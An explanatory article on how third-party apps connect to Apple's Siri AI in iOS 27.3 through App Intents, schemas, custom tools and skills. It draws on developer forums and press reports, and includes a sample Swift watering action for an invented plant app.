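# Siri AI and third-party apps in iOS 27.3: App Intents, tools, skills and who can use them

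## Siri AI, App Intents and what Apple announced in November 2026

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt assistant for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro. People speak or type to it in ordinary language, and it answers questions, finds things in their messages and photos, and carries out tasks in their apps. Apple released it to the public in September 2026. At first, it could act on free-form requests in another company's app only if Apple had described that kind of app in advance. On 3 November 2026, Apple opened a test stage, the Developer Preview, in which any app can offer its content and actions to Siri AI. Apps do this through App Intents, Apple's framework (ready-made code that developers build on) for declaring what an app can do and what content it holds.

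### From the first promise to the release

Apple promised much of this more than two years before releasing it. On 10 June 2024 Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, the umbrella name for its AI features, and a Siri that would act on what was on the screen, draw on a person's own information and take "hundreds of new actions" in Apple's apps and other companies' apps. If a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Asked when Mom's flight was landing, Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking to give an arrival time. App Intents was part of the plan from the start. According to Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024), the actions that developers could define with it laid the groundwork for the more powerful assistant.

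Some smaller improvements arrived on time, including a more conversational tone and the option of passing harder questions to ChatGPT, but the rest did not. On 7 March 2025 Apple confirmed that the work was taking longer than it had thought and now expected to deliver "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). Customers brought a class action for false advertising, which Apple agreed to settle for $250 million, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026).

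On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) reintroduced the overdue abilities as Siri AI, which it called "an entirely new version of Siri". Siri AI runs partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers for its AI features. In a second release that day, Apple told developers that it had built the underlying models in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models, and that apps would connect to Siri AI through App Intents. Developers could start testing immediately.

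The public release followed on 14 September 2026 with the version 27 systems. Apple began rolling out Siri AI as a beta in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to follow in October (Apple, 2026). According to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), people had to join a waitlist, and iPhone users needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 itself runs on models back to the iPhone 11.

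An app can contribute to two of Siri AI's abilities, personal context and onscreen awareness. Personal context lets Siri AI use information from a person's own messages, mail, photos and app content, for instance to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Onscreen awareness lets it use what is currently on the display, so someone reading a text about a potluck can ask what to bring without explaining which potluck.

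### App Intents from the beginning

By default, an app's functions and data are available only within the app. Apple introduced App Intents in 2022 so that developers could make the parts they choose available to Siri and other system features. Developers describe these parts in code as actions and content.

Leafbook is an invented app for looking after houseplants. Its users keep a list of their plants and tap a button each time they water one. The developer thinks people with wet hands would like to record a watering without opening the app, and so declares an **app intent**, "log a watering". An app intent is one declared action of an app, with typed inputs, meaning that each input accepts only one kind of value. This intent takes a required plant, an optional number for the amount of water, and an optional date.

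Apple's developer documentation page *Getting started with the App Intents framework* says that every app intent must declare its inputs, have a title and description that Siri and other features can display, contain the code that performs the action, and return a result or an error so that the system can determine whether the action worked. In Leafbook, the code adds a line to the plant's record. The page also advises developers against writing near-duplicate intents. For example, a music app should have one intent for playing music, with an input for the song or album, rather than separate intents for songs and albums. Leafbook likewise needs a single watering action that works for both ferns and cacti.

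The system has built-in types for numbers and dates, but none for a Leafbook plant, so the developer declares one as an **app entity**, a type that represents one kind of content in an app. The plant entity's properties are its name, its species, the room where it stands and the date it was last watered. A property with a short fixed list of values, such as low, medium or bright light, can use a simpler type called an app enum. Each entity also has a unique identifier and comes with a query, which is code the system uses to find the plants in Leafbook that match "kitchen fern". The entity is a lightweight stand-in for Leafbook's own records, which remain the authoritative version. Apple suggests that developers declare only the things people see and handle in the app.

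When the developer builds the app, the compiler, which turns source code into a finished program, also generates the information that system features need to find these declarations. Apple's *App Intents*, the framework's overview page, lists a range of features that use the declarations, including the Action button on the side of an iPhone. Three of these features matter most here.

- Spotlight, the system's search, uses the content. Someone types "fern", sees the kitchen fern among the results and taps it, and Leafbook opens at that plant.
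- Shortcuts, an Apple app in which people chain actions into routines of their own, uses the actions. A Leafbook user could build a routine that logs a watering for the fern and then creates a reminder for the following week.
- Siri uses both. It takes a spoken or typed request, finds the plant through the query, fills in the inputs and runs the action.

The developer can also attach an entity to the part of the screen that displays it. Apple's documentation gives the example of a music app displaying a song. If the app has attached the song's entity, a person can say "play this song" without giving Siri more details.

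People can't necessarily trigger an app intent by voice. For that, most apps have relied on the **App Shortcut**, an app intent tied to set phrases that name the app, such as "log a watering in Leafbook". When Apple introduced the framework, it stressed that App Shortcuts work by voice without any setup. Despite the similar name, they differ from the routines people can build themselves in the Shortcuts app, because the developer provides them ready-made.

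Jordan Morgan develops Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches. In *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, Morgan (2026) describes how a coach can say "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri runs the action and asks for the team, name, position and jersey number. The coach has to use the expected phrase and then answer each question. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, calls App Shortcuts a developer's main access to Siri until then. Freer requests worked only in apps that fitted one of Apple's schemas, which are templates for common actions and content in areas such as calendars, reminders and messages. Apple had no schemas for basketball or houseplants.

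### The announcement of 3 November 2026

Apple announced the change in a note on its developer site, together with version 27.3 betas of its systems for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. The preview leaves out watchOS, the Apple Watch's system, although Siri AI runs on the watch. In the note's opening sentence, quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), Apple says the Developer Preview "enables any developer to integrate their app with Siri AI". Apple also gives a commercial reason there, which is that businesses get new ways to reach and serve their customers.

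Apple's examples fit that reason, because checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order are jobs for the apps of couriers, restaurants and shops. The longer passage of the note quoted in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) contains three new things.

The first is custom actions, which developers design without a template from Apple. Siri AI can now carry out such an action once the developer has marked its app intent as a tool, meaning an action that Siri AI may call directly. A Leafbook user could then say "I just gave the kitchen fern half a litre, note that in Leafbook", and Siri AI would find the action and fill in its inputs from the request.

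Apple also introduced skills, which are written instructions inside an app for combining several Siri AI actions when a request is complex. In Leafbook, if a user mentions a two-week holiday, Siri AI might follow a skill to find the plants that will need water in that time, then set a reminder for a neighbour.

The last addition lets Siri AI bring up any entity in the Spotlight semantic index, a system store of app content that it can search by meaning as well as by exact words. Before 27.3, Siri AI could bring up an entity from the index only if it fitted an existing schema. The change matters a good deal to an app like Leafbook, whose houseplants don't fit schemas such as those for messages, photos or appointments, provided that the developer adds the plants to the index.

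Viticci calls all this a major reversal for a mid-cycle update and says that Siri AI is "no longer a specialized, domain-specific assistant". The timing also surprised developers such as Greg Pierce, quoted by Tsai, who had not expected anything like it before Apple's next developer conference. Viticci notes that an app benefits from the new route only if its developer modernises its app intents and does the work of integrating with Siri. The old templates, called schemas, remain available. Voorhees reports that, at an online session for developers that week, Apple described them as still the best bet for getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already done the work to ensure that they function.

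Apple started rolling out the new capabilities in its own apps first. The note lists fifteen: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Finder, Files, Preview, Safari, Maps, Weather, Photos, Music and Shortcuts. Its two examples are finding a coffee shop that the person visited last week and archiving files that nobody has opened for over a year. *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Apple suggests people explore the new actions by asking Siri AI what each of these apps can do.

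### What a developer beta is

All of this arrived in a developer beta, an unfinished version that Apple gives developers early so they can adapt and test their apps. A public beta for volunteers usually comes next, then the finished version for everyone. For iOS 27, the developer beta came out on 8 June 2026, with public betas due in July and the finished system in the autumn, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

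Testers can easily install a developer beta on an iPhone by going to General and then Software Update in the Settings app and choosing it from the list of beta updates. Early versions can be unreliable, and 9to5Mac's *Here’s what’s new with iOS 27 beta 3* advises against installing them.

Apple also uses "beta" for Siri AI itself, even in the finished version of iOS 27, to warn customers that the assistant is still incomplete. Someone with an ordinary iPhone in November 2026 could therefore be using the Siri AI beta without the iOS 27.3 beta, and would see none of the new integrations.

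The Developer Preview lets developers build and test the new integrations, but not yet release them through the App Store. Quintet reports that in the spring Apple will accept App Store submissions that use them.

Tsai put quotation marks around "all" in the post's title, and Apple's "any developer" warrants the same caution. The announcement raises the questions of what an app can now do with Siri AI that it could not do before, and for whom, since the developer must be able to ship the app and the customer must be able to use Siri AI.

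## How Siri AI worked with other companies' apps before iOS 27.3

Until iOS 27.3, free-form requests in other companies' apps depended on Apple's schemas. A **schema** is a template for one common action or kind of content, including the inputs, properties and results that the system expects. A **domain** is a group of schemas for one category of task, such as mail, photos or messages. *App schema domains*, Apple's reference page for developers, gives the example of an email app whose developer has matched an action to the schema for creating a draft. The system can then run that action when someone wants to start a new email in that app.

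A developer who uses schemas still declares the app intents and app entities described above, and adds a line of code before each declaration to name the schema it matches.

### Adopting a schema

Niemeyer (2026) demonstrates the process in *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session from Apple's June developer conference, using UnicornChat, a sample app for exchanging messages with unicorns. The app already declares its contacts and messages as entities. In Xcode, Apple's programming tool, Niemeyer selects the "sendMessage" schema from the messages domain. This schema sets the inputs, including the recipient and the message content. Niemeyer connects them to the app's existing code for sending messages, then returns the sent message to the system as an entity.

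In the demonstration, Niemeyer asks Siri to message Glow in UnicornChat for film recommendations. Siri finds the contact named Glow, fills in the text and runs the action without opening the app.

Niemeyer never lists the ways people might ask for this, because Apple has already done so. Apple's summary of the June *Apple Intelligence Group Lab*, a question session with its engineers, describes schemas as designed by Apple and fine-tuned to work with system features (Apple, 2026). In *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, a post from the summer, the Elite Hoops developer Morgan wrote that Apple had "trained Siri to the moon and back" on them. Neither source explains what the training involved.

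Supporting a whole domain can take a lot of work. Apple's *Mail*, the page for the email domain, lists twelve schemas for actions, with sample phrases for each. For instance, "Set subject to coffee session" should update a draft, and "Archive emails from Nancy" should archive messages. The page also lists five schemas for content, covering accounts, drafts, mailboxes, messages and threads. An app that supports any one of the twelve actions must support all of them, which Xcode checks when it builds the app. Users can therefore use the same phrases in every email app that adopts the domain.

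A smaller version of this rule applies to UnicornChat. Its first build fails because the app can send messages but can't draft them, and Siri needs a draft when it has to ask for confirmation before sending. Xcode provides sample code for the missing action, and Niemeyer writes the rest.

The available schemas can also be an awkward fit for an app's content. In the forum thread *App Intents + Siri AI*, a developer describes having to present their app's "galleries" to the system as albums, because the Photos domain has albums and developers can't write their own schemas.

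### The domains in iOS 27.0

Apple sorts its domains into three groups, and only the primary group works with Siri AI.

| Group | Domains | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Audio, Calendar, Camera, Clock, Files, Mail, Maps, Messages, Notes, Phone, Photos, Reminders, System and in-app search | Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features |
| Shortcuts-specific | Books, Browser, Journaling, Presentation, Reader, Spreadsheet, Whiteboard, Word processor | The Shortcuts app |
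| Single-purpose | Assistant, Visual intelligence | One other system feature each |

The Assistant domain lets people in Japan open a conversational app from the iPhone's side button. Visual intelligence shows an app's search results when someone points the camera at something relevant.

Siri AI doesn't use the domains in the Shortcuts-specific group, as a reply in the forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?* confirmed. Books is one of those domains, so the developer of an ebook reader could adopt all of its schemas correctly and gain nothing in Siri AI.

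Most of the primary domains correspond to apps that Apple makes. There is no domain for finance, shopping or exercise. The search domain is the broadest, since many kinds of app let people search for things and open them. Leafbook could presumably use it to find a fern, but not to record that someone has watered one.

Developers could also combine domains. When one asked at Apple's lab about a time-tracking app that only partly matched the timer and calendar types, Apple advised adopting only what fit, even if that was just the timers.

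Apple had taken a similar approach with SiriKit, the framework that first opened Siri to other companies' apps. It announced SiriKit on 13 June 2016, according to MacRumors' *Apple Opens Siri to Third-Party Developers With iOS 10*. MacStories' *Siri* lists seven domains at launch: calls, messages, payments, photos, ride booking, workouts and car controls through CarPlay. An eighth, restaurant reservations, required Apple's individual approval. As with schemas, Siri interpreted the sentence and passed the app the pieces it needed, such as a recipient and a text. SiriKit launched without domains for note-taking, media playback, task lists and calendars, all of which have domains in iOS 27.0. Payments, rides and workouts are missing from the newer list of primary domains. SiriKit is still in use. In the forum thread *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App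 Intent schema*, a developer found that iOS 27 used an app's old SiriKit action for adding tasks on a device without Apple Intelligence, and the new reminders schema on a device with it.

### The hiking app that fitted no domain

Developers noticed the gaps within days of the June announcement. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's forum, zulfishah asked what to do with an app whose actions include creating tags and attaching them to contacts. Apple's documentation didn't answer the question. Its introductory guide said only that Siri AI would "work better" with a known schema, which another developer in the thread took as a hint that it might also work without one.

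A developer posting as quasistoic thought the answer was clearly no, and used Apple's own sample code to show why. The sample is a hiking app with an entity called TrailEntity. Trails fit none of the domains, so a person with this app couldn't ask Siri AI to compare routes or pick a trail, and the developer had no way to make it possible. Since the beta had only just come out, quasistoic suggested three remedies:

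- Apple could explain how to describe entities and actions that have no matching domain, so that the work would become useful once the restriction was lifted.
- Developers could define or propose domains of their own.
- The model on the device could infer a domain from a well-described entity when there was no exact match.

Albert, from Apple's developer relations team, didn't address any of these. Albert pointed quasistoic to Apple's question sessions and advised against filing a bug report because this looked more like an enhancement request. quasistoic had filed it as a suggestion and drafted a question for the live session.

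Apple's summary of the lab includes a question in nearly the same words. Apple advised developers to adopt the parts of schemas that fit, make content available through Spotlight, attach entities to what the app shows on screen, and extend the integration as the platform evolved. This advice offered part of the first remedy, but Apple gave no sign that it would allow custom domains or drop the requirement for a schema.

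After another session, quasistoic reported that Apple's engineers had repeatedly stressed that Siri could find entities without a schema but could take only actions that conformed to one. On this account, Siri AI could find a trail in the hiking app but couldn't do anything with it.

The first of these points is doubtful. It agrees with Apple's June announcement (2026) that personal context would extend to other companies' apps "when developers integrate with Spotlight", which didn't mention schemas. But *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* describes a different result from a developer's test of TravelTracking, another of Apple's sample apps. The app had added its landmarks to the index, and they appeared in the device's ordinary search, but asking Siri to "Find Mount Fuji in TravelTracking" produced nothing. Apple's November note, as quoted by Tsai, supports this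 result, since it describes the ability to bring up entities that fit no schema as new.

quasistoic also proposed a workaround, untested. A developer could build an AI agent into the app and offer it to Siri through the messages domain, as though it were someone to write to. A hiker would ask Siri to send the agent a message about two trails, and the agent would do the comparing. That is a lot of machinery for a hiking app, and it gives an idea of how far developers were prepared to go to get around the missing domain.

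### App Shortcuts as the fallback

Apple's official recommendation for actions without a schema was to use App Shortcuts, which have set phrases. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer who signed as James called App Shortcuts the best way to integrate such actions with Siri. An app can offer up to ten App Shortcuts, but the developer who had asked already had more than ten actions. Divya Ravi, a senior iOS engineer, replied in the same thread that schema-based actions don't count towards this limit.

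The set phrases work poorly for some requests. Another developer in the thread wanted people using their speaker-control app to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4". The speaker and number vary each time, and the settings change often.

Apple said that Siri had become less strict about the wording of the phrases. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, Albert wrote that Siri could now recognise wording similar to the phrases in an app's code, and that developers only had to rebuild their apps with the latest tools. A developer replied that in practice the phrases still had to be exact. The TravelTracking tester got results only with a set phrase or something extremely close to it. Even then, when asked in a follow-up to text a landmark's description to Jane, Siri wrote something like "Niagara Falls is located in North America" instead of using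 the description stored in the app.

Other developers reported worse results. One in *App Intents + Siri AI* used the exact phrase, and Siri told them to open the app and do the task by hand. Another said that App Shortcuts failed about half the time. The developer with the galleries had adopted the Photos schemas and confirmed with Apple's testing tools that the actions were available, but Siri didn't run them in the first two betas. Sometimes Siri refused a request, then carried it out after the developer insisted that the app supported it. Albert advised triggering the failure, capturing the device's diagnostic logs at once and sending them to Apple.

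These complaints come from a handful of developers testing early software, and people whose apps worked had less reason to post, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate for the finished iOS 27. Benjamin Mayo had a better experience over the summer. He wrote in *The New Siri AI* that Siri AI could "pretty reliably" find and run the right action if one existed. If none existed, it couldn't help, and Mayo found this equally true of Apple's own apps and settings.

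### Battery levels from Tessie

In July 2026, testers of the third iOS 27 beta found Siri AI reading information from apps that didn't seem to belong to any domain. Lovejoy reports in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that two of them asked about the battery in their Tesla. Siri asked permission to use Tessie, an independent app for Tesla cars, and then answered with information from it. The official Tesla app didn't work, but Ford's app did for a third tester. One of Lovejoy's colleagues tried with a different electric car without success.

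The tests showed that Siri AI could fetch a current figure from at least two third-party apps, although Apple had no primary domain for cars. They also showed that being the official app for a product made no difference. The outcome must have depended on something in the apps or in Apple's support for them, but neither Lovejoy nor Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* establishes what. Cult of Mac writes that the feature was "apparently" based on App Intents and that Apple had published no list of supported apps.

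All the reported requests were for the battery level. Nobody reported asking Siri AI to start charging or unlock a door, so the tests don't contradict what Apple's engineers had said about actions needing a schema, and they shouldn't be read as showing an early version of the November change.

### Why Apple chose schemas, and what remains of them

Someone at the June lab asked why Apple used fixed schemas when AI systems such as GPT and Claude could work from flexible instructions written in Markdown, a simple text format. According to Apple's summary, the company deliberately chose them for consistency and privacy. Fixed schemas let Apple guarantee a predictable and safe experience across apps, which would be harder with an open system.

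Apple had limited SiriKit for similar reasons. MacRumors' *Third-Party Siri Support in iOS 10 'Long-Overdue' and 'Useful in Everyday Life'* (2016) lists privacy, control over the Siri experience and the need to develop Siri's understanding of language. A fixed list is also easier to test, since Apple can try a known set of actions in advance and Xcode can catch incomplete ones. This last reason is an inference from how schemas work, and Apple didn't give it at the lab.

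Some developers suspected neglect. One wrote in *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* that the schemas had "barely changed" since their introduction two years earlier. Apple dropped its objection to open systems five months after the lab, when it introduced custom actions and skills written in Markdown, very close to what the questioner had described.

Viticci writes that the limitation to certain kinds of app is "entirely going away". From 27.3, an action without a schema can take part as a tool. Voorhees passes on Apple's advice to prefer schemas. The two accounts can both be true, because the advice concerns how likely Siri AI is to respond properly rather than which apps can take part, and only schemas come with Apple's own preparation and testing.

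Suppose Leafbook gains a list of jobs, such as repotting the fern in April. Adding a job is close to creating a reminder, so the developer would be better off using Apple's reminders schemas, because Siri AI already has the likely wordings for them. Recording half a litre of water still doesn't fit any schema, but the developer can now offer it anyway. To do so, the developer has to describe the action clearly enough for Siri AI to choose it, then test it with the different ways people might ask. Voorhees gives no figures for how much more reliable the schemas are.

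For the hiking app, the change goes further than quasistoic's second and third remedies. A trail no longer needs a domain, so Apple hasn't invited developers to propose one, and Siri AI doesn't have to infer one.

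## Custom actions that Siri AI can call directly

Siri AI can call a custom action once the developer has marked its app intent as a **tool**. The hiking app could have a tool for comparing two trails, and Leafbook could have one for recording half a litre of water. A tool takes little more code than any other app intent. Recognising when a request calls for the tool is harder, because Apple hasn't prepared Siri AI for the action and the developer hasn't supplied set phrases. Siri AI has to work it out from the developer's description.

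### Marking an app intent as a tool

The developer starts with an ordinary app intent and puts a macro in front of it. A macro is a short instruction that the compiler expands into longer code. AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026) gives this one as `@AppIntent(.tool)`, citing an account of Apple's guidance by the news site Unite.AI. In Leafbook, a simplified watering action might look like this:

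```swift
@AppIntent(.tool)
struct LogWatering: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Log a Watering"
    static let description = IntentDescription(
        "Records that the user has watered a plant.")

    @Parameter(title: "Plant")
    var plant: PlantEntity

    @Parameter(title: "Amount", description: "Water in millilitres")
    var amount: Double?

    @Parameter(title: "Date")
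    var date: Date?

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
        // Add a line to the plant's record here.
        return .result()
    }
}
```

Everything below the first line is standard App Intents code, and Leafbook needs most of it anyway for the Shortcuts app. The titles and descriptions matter more in a tool because Siri AI uses them to interpret a sentence, whereas in Shortcuts they help a person fill in a form. Gubarenko's *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (2026), which summarises a question session held by Apple's engineers on 5 November, reports that good titles and descriptions help Siri infer both the values and their units. It warns that its paraphrases may contain some inaccuracies. If someone says they gave the fern half a litre, the words "Water in millilitres" should lead Siri AI to enter 500.

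According to AI Strides, actions that use a schema from a primary domain don't need the macro, but all others do, even if they already work as App Shortcuts. When someone at the session asked why Apple didn't just make developers' existing actions available, the engineers replied that choosing a tool from natural language is a different task from matching a set phrase. If Apple exposed every action automatically, some might respond to obvious requests but fail with unusual wording. The macro is a small code change, and having to add it encourages developers to test each action before release.

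### From a request to a result

Suppose a Leafbook user says "I just gave the kitchen fern half a litre, note that in Leafbook". Siri AI can act on this only if Leafbook's tools are available to it at that moment. Gubarenko gives four situations in which they are:

- The person names the app.
- The app is on the screen.
- The app has a Live Activity running, which is a notice that updates itself on the lock screen, such as the progress of a taxi.
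- A search has returned one of the app's entities.

Benjamin Mayo, quoted by Tsai, gives a ride-sharing app as an example. While its Live Activity is running, a passenger can say "change the ride address" without naming the app. AI Strides adds that people can leave out the name when the app is already part of the conversation.

In other situations people have to name the app, so a Leafbook user who is looking at the weather can't expect "I just watered the fern" to reach Leafbook. Apple's engineers said this restriction reduces ambiguity between apps. Actions with schemas work differently. If someone with three messaging apps asks to send a message without naming one, Siri can consider which app the person has used before. Developers can add to that history by reporting to the system what people do by hand in their apps. The engineers didn't describe a setting for choosing a default app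 for custom actions.

Once the tools are available, Siri AI has to choose one. Viticci reports that the software that does this is named the "agentic planner" in iOS 27's code. In the Leafbook example, it should pick the watering action, use the app's query to find the kitchen fern, and enter 500 as the amount.

Tools can take several values from one sentence, including free text. The engineers contrasted this with the limitations of App Shortcuts. A tool would suit the speaker-control app, since a single one could have separate inputs for the setting, the speaker and the number.

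Some requests, such as a flight search, include details that belong together. The developer can define an entity for the whole search, and Siri AI creates it when someone asks. The kitchen fern, by contrast, exists in Leafbook before anyone mentions it.

If a required input is missing, Siri AI should ask for it, as Siri already does with App Shortcuts. Someone who tells Leafbook only that they've done some watering would have to say which plant, but could leave out the amount, which is optional.

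The app's code then performs the action, and the app doesn't have to open on the screen. The developer can put the code in an App Intents extension, a small program that comes with the app and generally starts faster than it. If the app and the extension share the code, the system can use whichever is already running. The engineers gave no figure for how long people would wait.

Actions also don't move between devices automatically. When one developer wanted to control a Mac app from an iPhone, the engineers advised putting the app intents in both versions of the app and having them pass commands to each other.

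Finally, the code returns its result, and Siri AI can present it to the person. According to Voorhees, who expects iOS 27.3 in January 2027, developers can customise how information from their apps looks in Siri from that version onwards. Leafbook could show the fern's picture with the date and amount of its latest watering.

### Adding Maya to the Tigers

Elite Hoops, the basketball app, has an app intent that creates a player and another that opens a team. Its existing App Shortcut only adds a player, and Siri asks for each detail in turn. Morgan could have chained the two actions in a shortcut, but would have had to connect the steps in advance.

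With both intents marked as tools, the coach could put everything into one request. In Morgan's example, the coach asks Siri to "add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops", says she's a point guard and number 12, and ends with "then open that team". The table shows what each part of the request would supply.

| Part of the request | App intent | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "add" | Create a player | The choice of action |
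| "Maya" | Create a player | The name |
| "the Tigers" | Create a player | The team |
| "in Elite Hoops" | Both | The app whose tools Siri AI should use |
| "point guard" | Create a player | The position |
| "number 12" | Create a player | The jersey number |
| "then open" | Open a team | The choice of action, and its place after the first one |
| "that team" | Open a team | The team, which Siri AI has to carry over from earlier in the request |

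Siri AI can enter the name in the app exactly as the coach says it, but it has to find the Tigers among the teams in Elite Hoops so that Maya joins the existing team. It also has to interpret "she" as Maya and "that team" as the Tigers. If the coach leaves out the jersey number, Siri AI should need to ask only for that.

Morgan describes how the system is meant to work and doesn't report a test. The post appeared the day after Apple's announcement, and Morgan still had to add the macro to both intents.

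Later in Morgan's imagined conversation, the coach asks for the team's press break plays, which are used to get the ball past defenders pressing all over the court, and says the team is running them that night. The coach then asks Siri to email the notes on those plays to Coach Jones using Mail, without naming Elite Hoops again or listing the plays. Siri AI would identify the plays from the coach's previous request. Morgan points out that Maya joining the team wouldn't by itself reveal the game plan to Siri AI.

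A coach could already do each of these things with the app or a shortcut, but Siri AI can now put the steps together during the conversation. In June, a developer asked on Apple's forum how Siri AI would combine several app intents to carry out a compound request. At the November session, the engineers said Siri could chain tools even if the developer hadn't written a skill, although a skill can guide it through more complex requests.

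### Forty tools per app

An app can have at most 40 tools, according to Gubarenko. The figure came up when someone asked whether offering more actions made Siri worse at choosing the right one. The engineers recommended offering only the tools people need for meaningful tasks and keeping each one focused, for example on searching for a product or adding it to a shopping basket. They also advised developers to test whether the number of tools affects how reliably Siri chooses the right one.

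Forty is four times the limit for App Shortcuts and more than enough for Leafbook, but a large photo editor or spreadsheet app could easily have more than 40 commands. In TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), the automation specialist Matthew Cassinelli suggests treating an app's menu bar as a list of possible app intents and prioritizing the ones people are likely to use with Siri.

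Some of Apple's other rules affect how quickly an app uses up its 40 tools. An action that opens something generally has to be tied to one kind of entity, so Elite Hoops would need separate actions for opening a team and opening a play. The engineers weren't sure whether Apple's existing schema for opening things could cover both, and suggested that developers try it.

The engineers recommended that tools for acting on many items accept them all at once. For example, if Leafbook's watering tool accepted a list, Siri AI could record the watering of twelve plants in one call instead of twelve. To save work, the app can also pass the plants' identifiers to the tool without loading their full details.

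Developers should also combine steps that must always happen in the same order into one tool. For example, a shop might need to check its stock before taking a payment. If those were separate tools, Siri AI could call them in the wrong order or skip one. A single tool would run both in the order the developer wrote. Adding a player and opening a team can remain separate, because a coach will often want to do only one of them.

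### Private Cloud Compute

Siri AI chooses a tool and fills in its inputs partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI tasks too demanding for a phone or computer alone. Gubarenko reports that a request sent there includes information about the app's tools and the values for their inputs. For Leafbook, that would include the watering tool's description, the fern and the amount of water. The app's own code still adds the watering to the plant's record.

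Many cloud services can read and keep the data people send them. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists in an interview that Private Cloud Compute doesn't store requests, that Apple can't access them, and that they are used only to carry out the person's command. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, a German report on the interview, adds that outside researchers can continuously check the system.

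Apple doesn't own all the servers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported in June that the Gemini-based models in Private Cloud Compute run in Google Cloud on NVIDIA hardware. Apple's security blog, which he quotes, says Apple worked with both companies to extend the system for the most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use". Siri AI's use of app tools seems to fit that description, so Google's data centres probably handle at least some of these requests. Gubarenko's account of the engineers' answer doesn't mention Google.

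Apple's promises about Private Cloud Compute also don't cover what an app does with the information it receives. If someone asks Siri AI to order a pizza, the restaurant's app still has to send the order and address to the restaurant, and what happens to that information then depends on the restaurant.

Custom tools need an internet connection in the Developer Preview, although Siri can still do some tasks on the device without one. This seriously limits the hiking app, because a hiker on a mountain with no signal couldn't compare two trails, even if the app had already downloaded both.

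### How tools compare with the Model Context Protocol

Voorhees compares Siri AI's tools to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use to work with other software. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. For example, a shop that wants its programmers' coding assistants to look up orders can write a program called an MCP server, which gives each assistant a tool's name, description and list of inputs. When a programmer asks about an order, the assistant chooses the tool and fills in the order number. The server looks up the order and returns the details.

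Siri AI's tools work in much the same way. The developer describes what the software can do, and an AI model decides when to use it, so nobody has to list the sentences people might say. Both approaches depend on clear descriptions. If an app has one tool called "update player" and another called "edit player", a model could easily choose the wrong one.

MCP tools and an app's tools for Siri AI differ mainly in which assistants can use them. Any assistant that supports MCP can connect to an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet, though someone usually has to set up the connection. An app's tools for Siri AI come with the app, and the macro makes them available to Apple's assistant, not to assistants in general. A company with an MCP server would still need to write app intents, but it could reuse its ideas about which actions to offer and how to describe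 them.

Apple also gives the model more help matching a request to an app's content. An app intent can require an entity, so the system has to turn "the Tigers" into a particular team before the action runs. An MCP tool usually receives text or an identifier, and the assistant may have to call a separate search tool first to find the right item. But Apple limits tools more tightly. MCP sets no maximum number of tools, though individual assistants may, and it doesn't require an app to be on the screen or part of the conversation.

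### Sharing actions with the Shortcuts app

Because tools are app intents, the same action can serve both Siri AI and the Shortcuts app. Anders Borum, who develops the programming app Working Copy, welcomed the new system. In a post quoted by Tsai, Borum writes that one app intent often works well for both, but that developers sometimes want a different one for each. Borum asked for a way to offer an app intent "only to Siri AI".

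In Leafbook, for example, someone adding a watering action to a routine in Shortcuts might want to choose a plant from a menu and enter an exact amount. A version for Siri AI might instead find the plant from a loose description, such as "the droopy one by the window". If both versions appeared in Shortcuts, people would see two watering actions with no obvious reason to choose one over the other.

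Developers can already do the reverse and make an action unavailable to Siri AI by leaving the macro off it. Tsai's 11 November post doesn't include a reply from Apple to Borum's request.

### Testing and reliability

Apple's Siri Integration Advisor in Xcode gives developers feedback on how they have set up the integration. Voorhees reports that the Xcode 27.3 beta also includes coding-agent skills, which are instructions for AI coding assistants on adding Siri support to an app and testing it.

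According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers recommended that developers begin with App Intents Testing, which checks the parts of an app that should behave the same way every time. Leafbook's developer could use it to confirm that the watering action updates the right record, that a search for "kitchen fern" finds the plant, and that the plant appears in Spotlight.

The developer can then write test requests with Siri Evaluations, a framework that checks which tools Siri AI calls and in what order. For Elite Hoops, one test could use the request about Maya and check that Siri AI creates the player before opening the Tigers. Siri Evaluations doesn't use another AI model to grade the answers, but Apple offers that in a separate framework for testing apps that use its AI models directly.

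A useful set of tests would include different ways of saying the same thing, such as "the fern's had its drink" or "put down half a litre for the kitchen fern". It would also include requests that shouldn't make Siri AI record a watering, such as a question about how often to water a fern. AI Strides recommends testing requests with the app on screen and in the background.

The engineers didn't say how often developers should repeat these tests. This could become a problem because Siri AI relies on models that run on servers, and Apple could update a model in a way that changes how Siri AI responds to an app, even if the app hasn't changed. The engineers also couldn't say whether limits on the use of Siri AI and Siri Evaluations would apply to the developer or to the person using the app.

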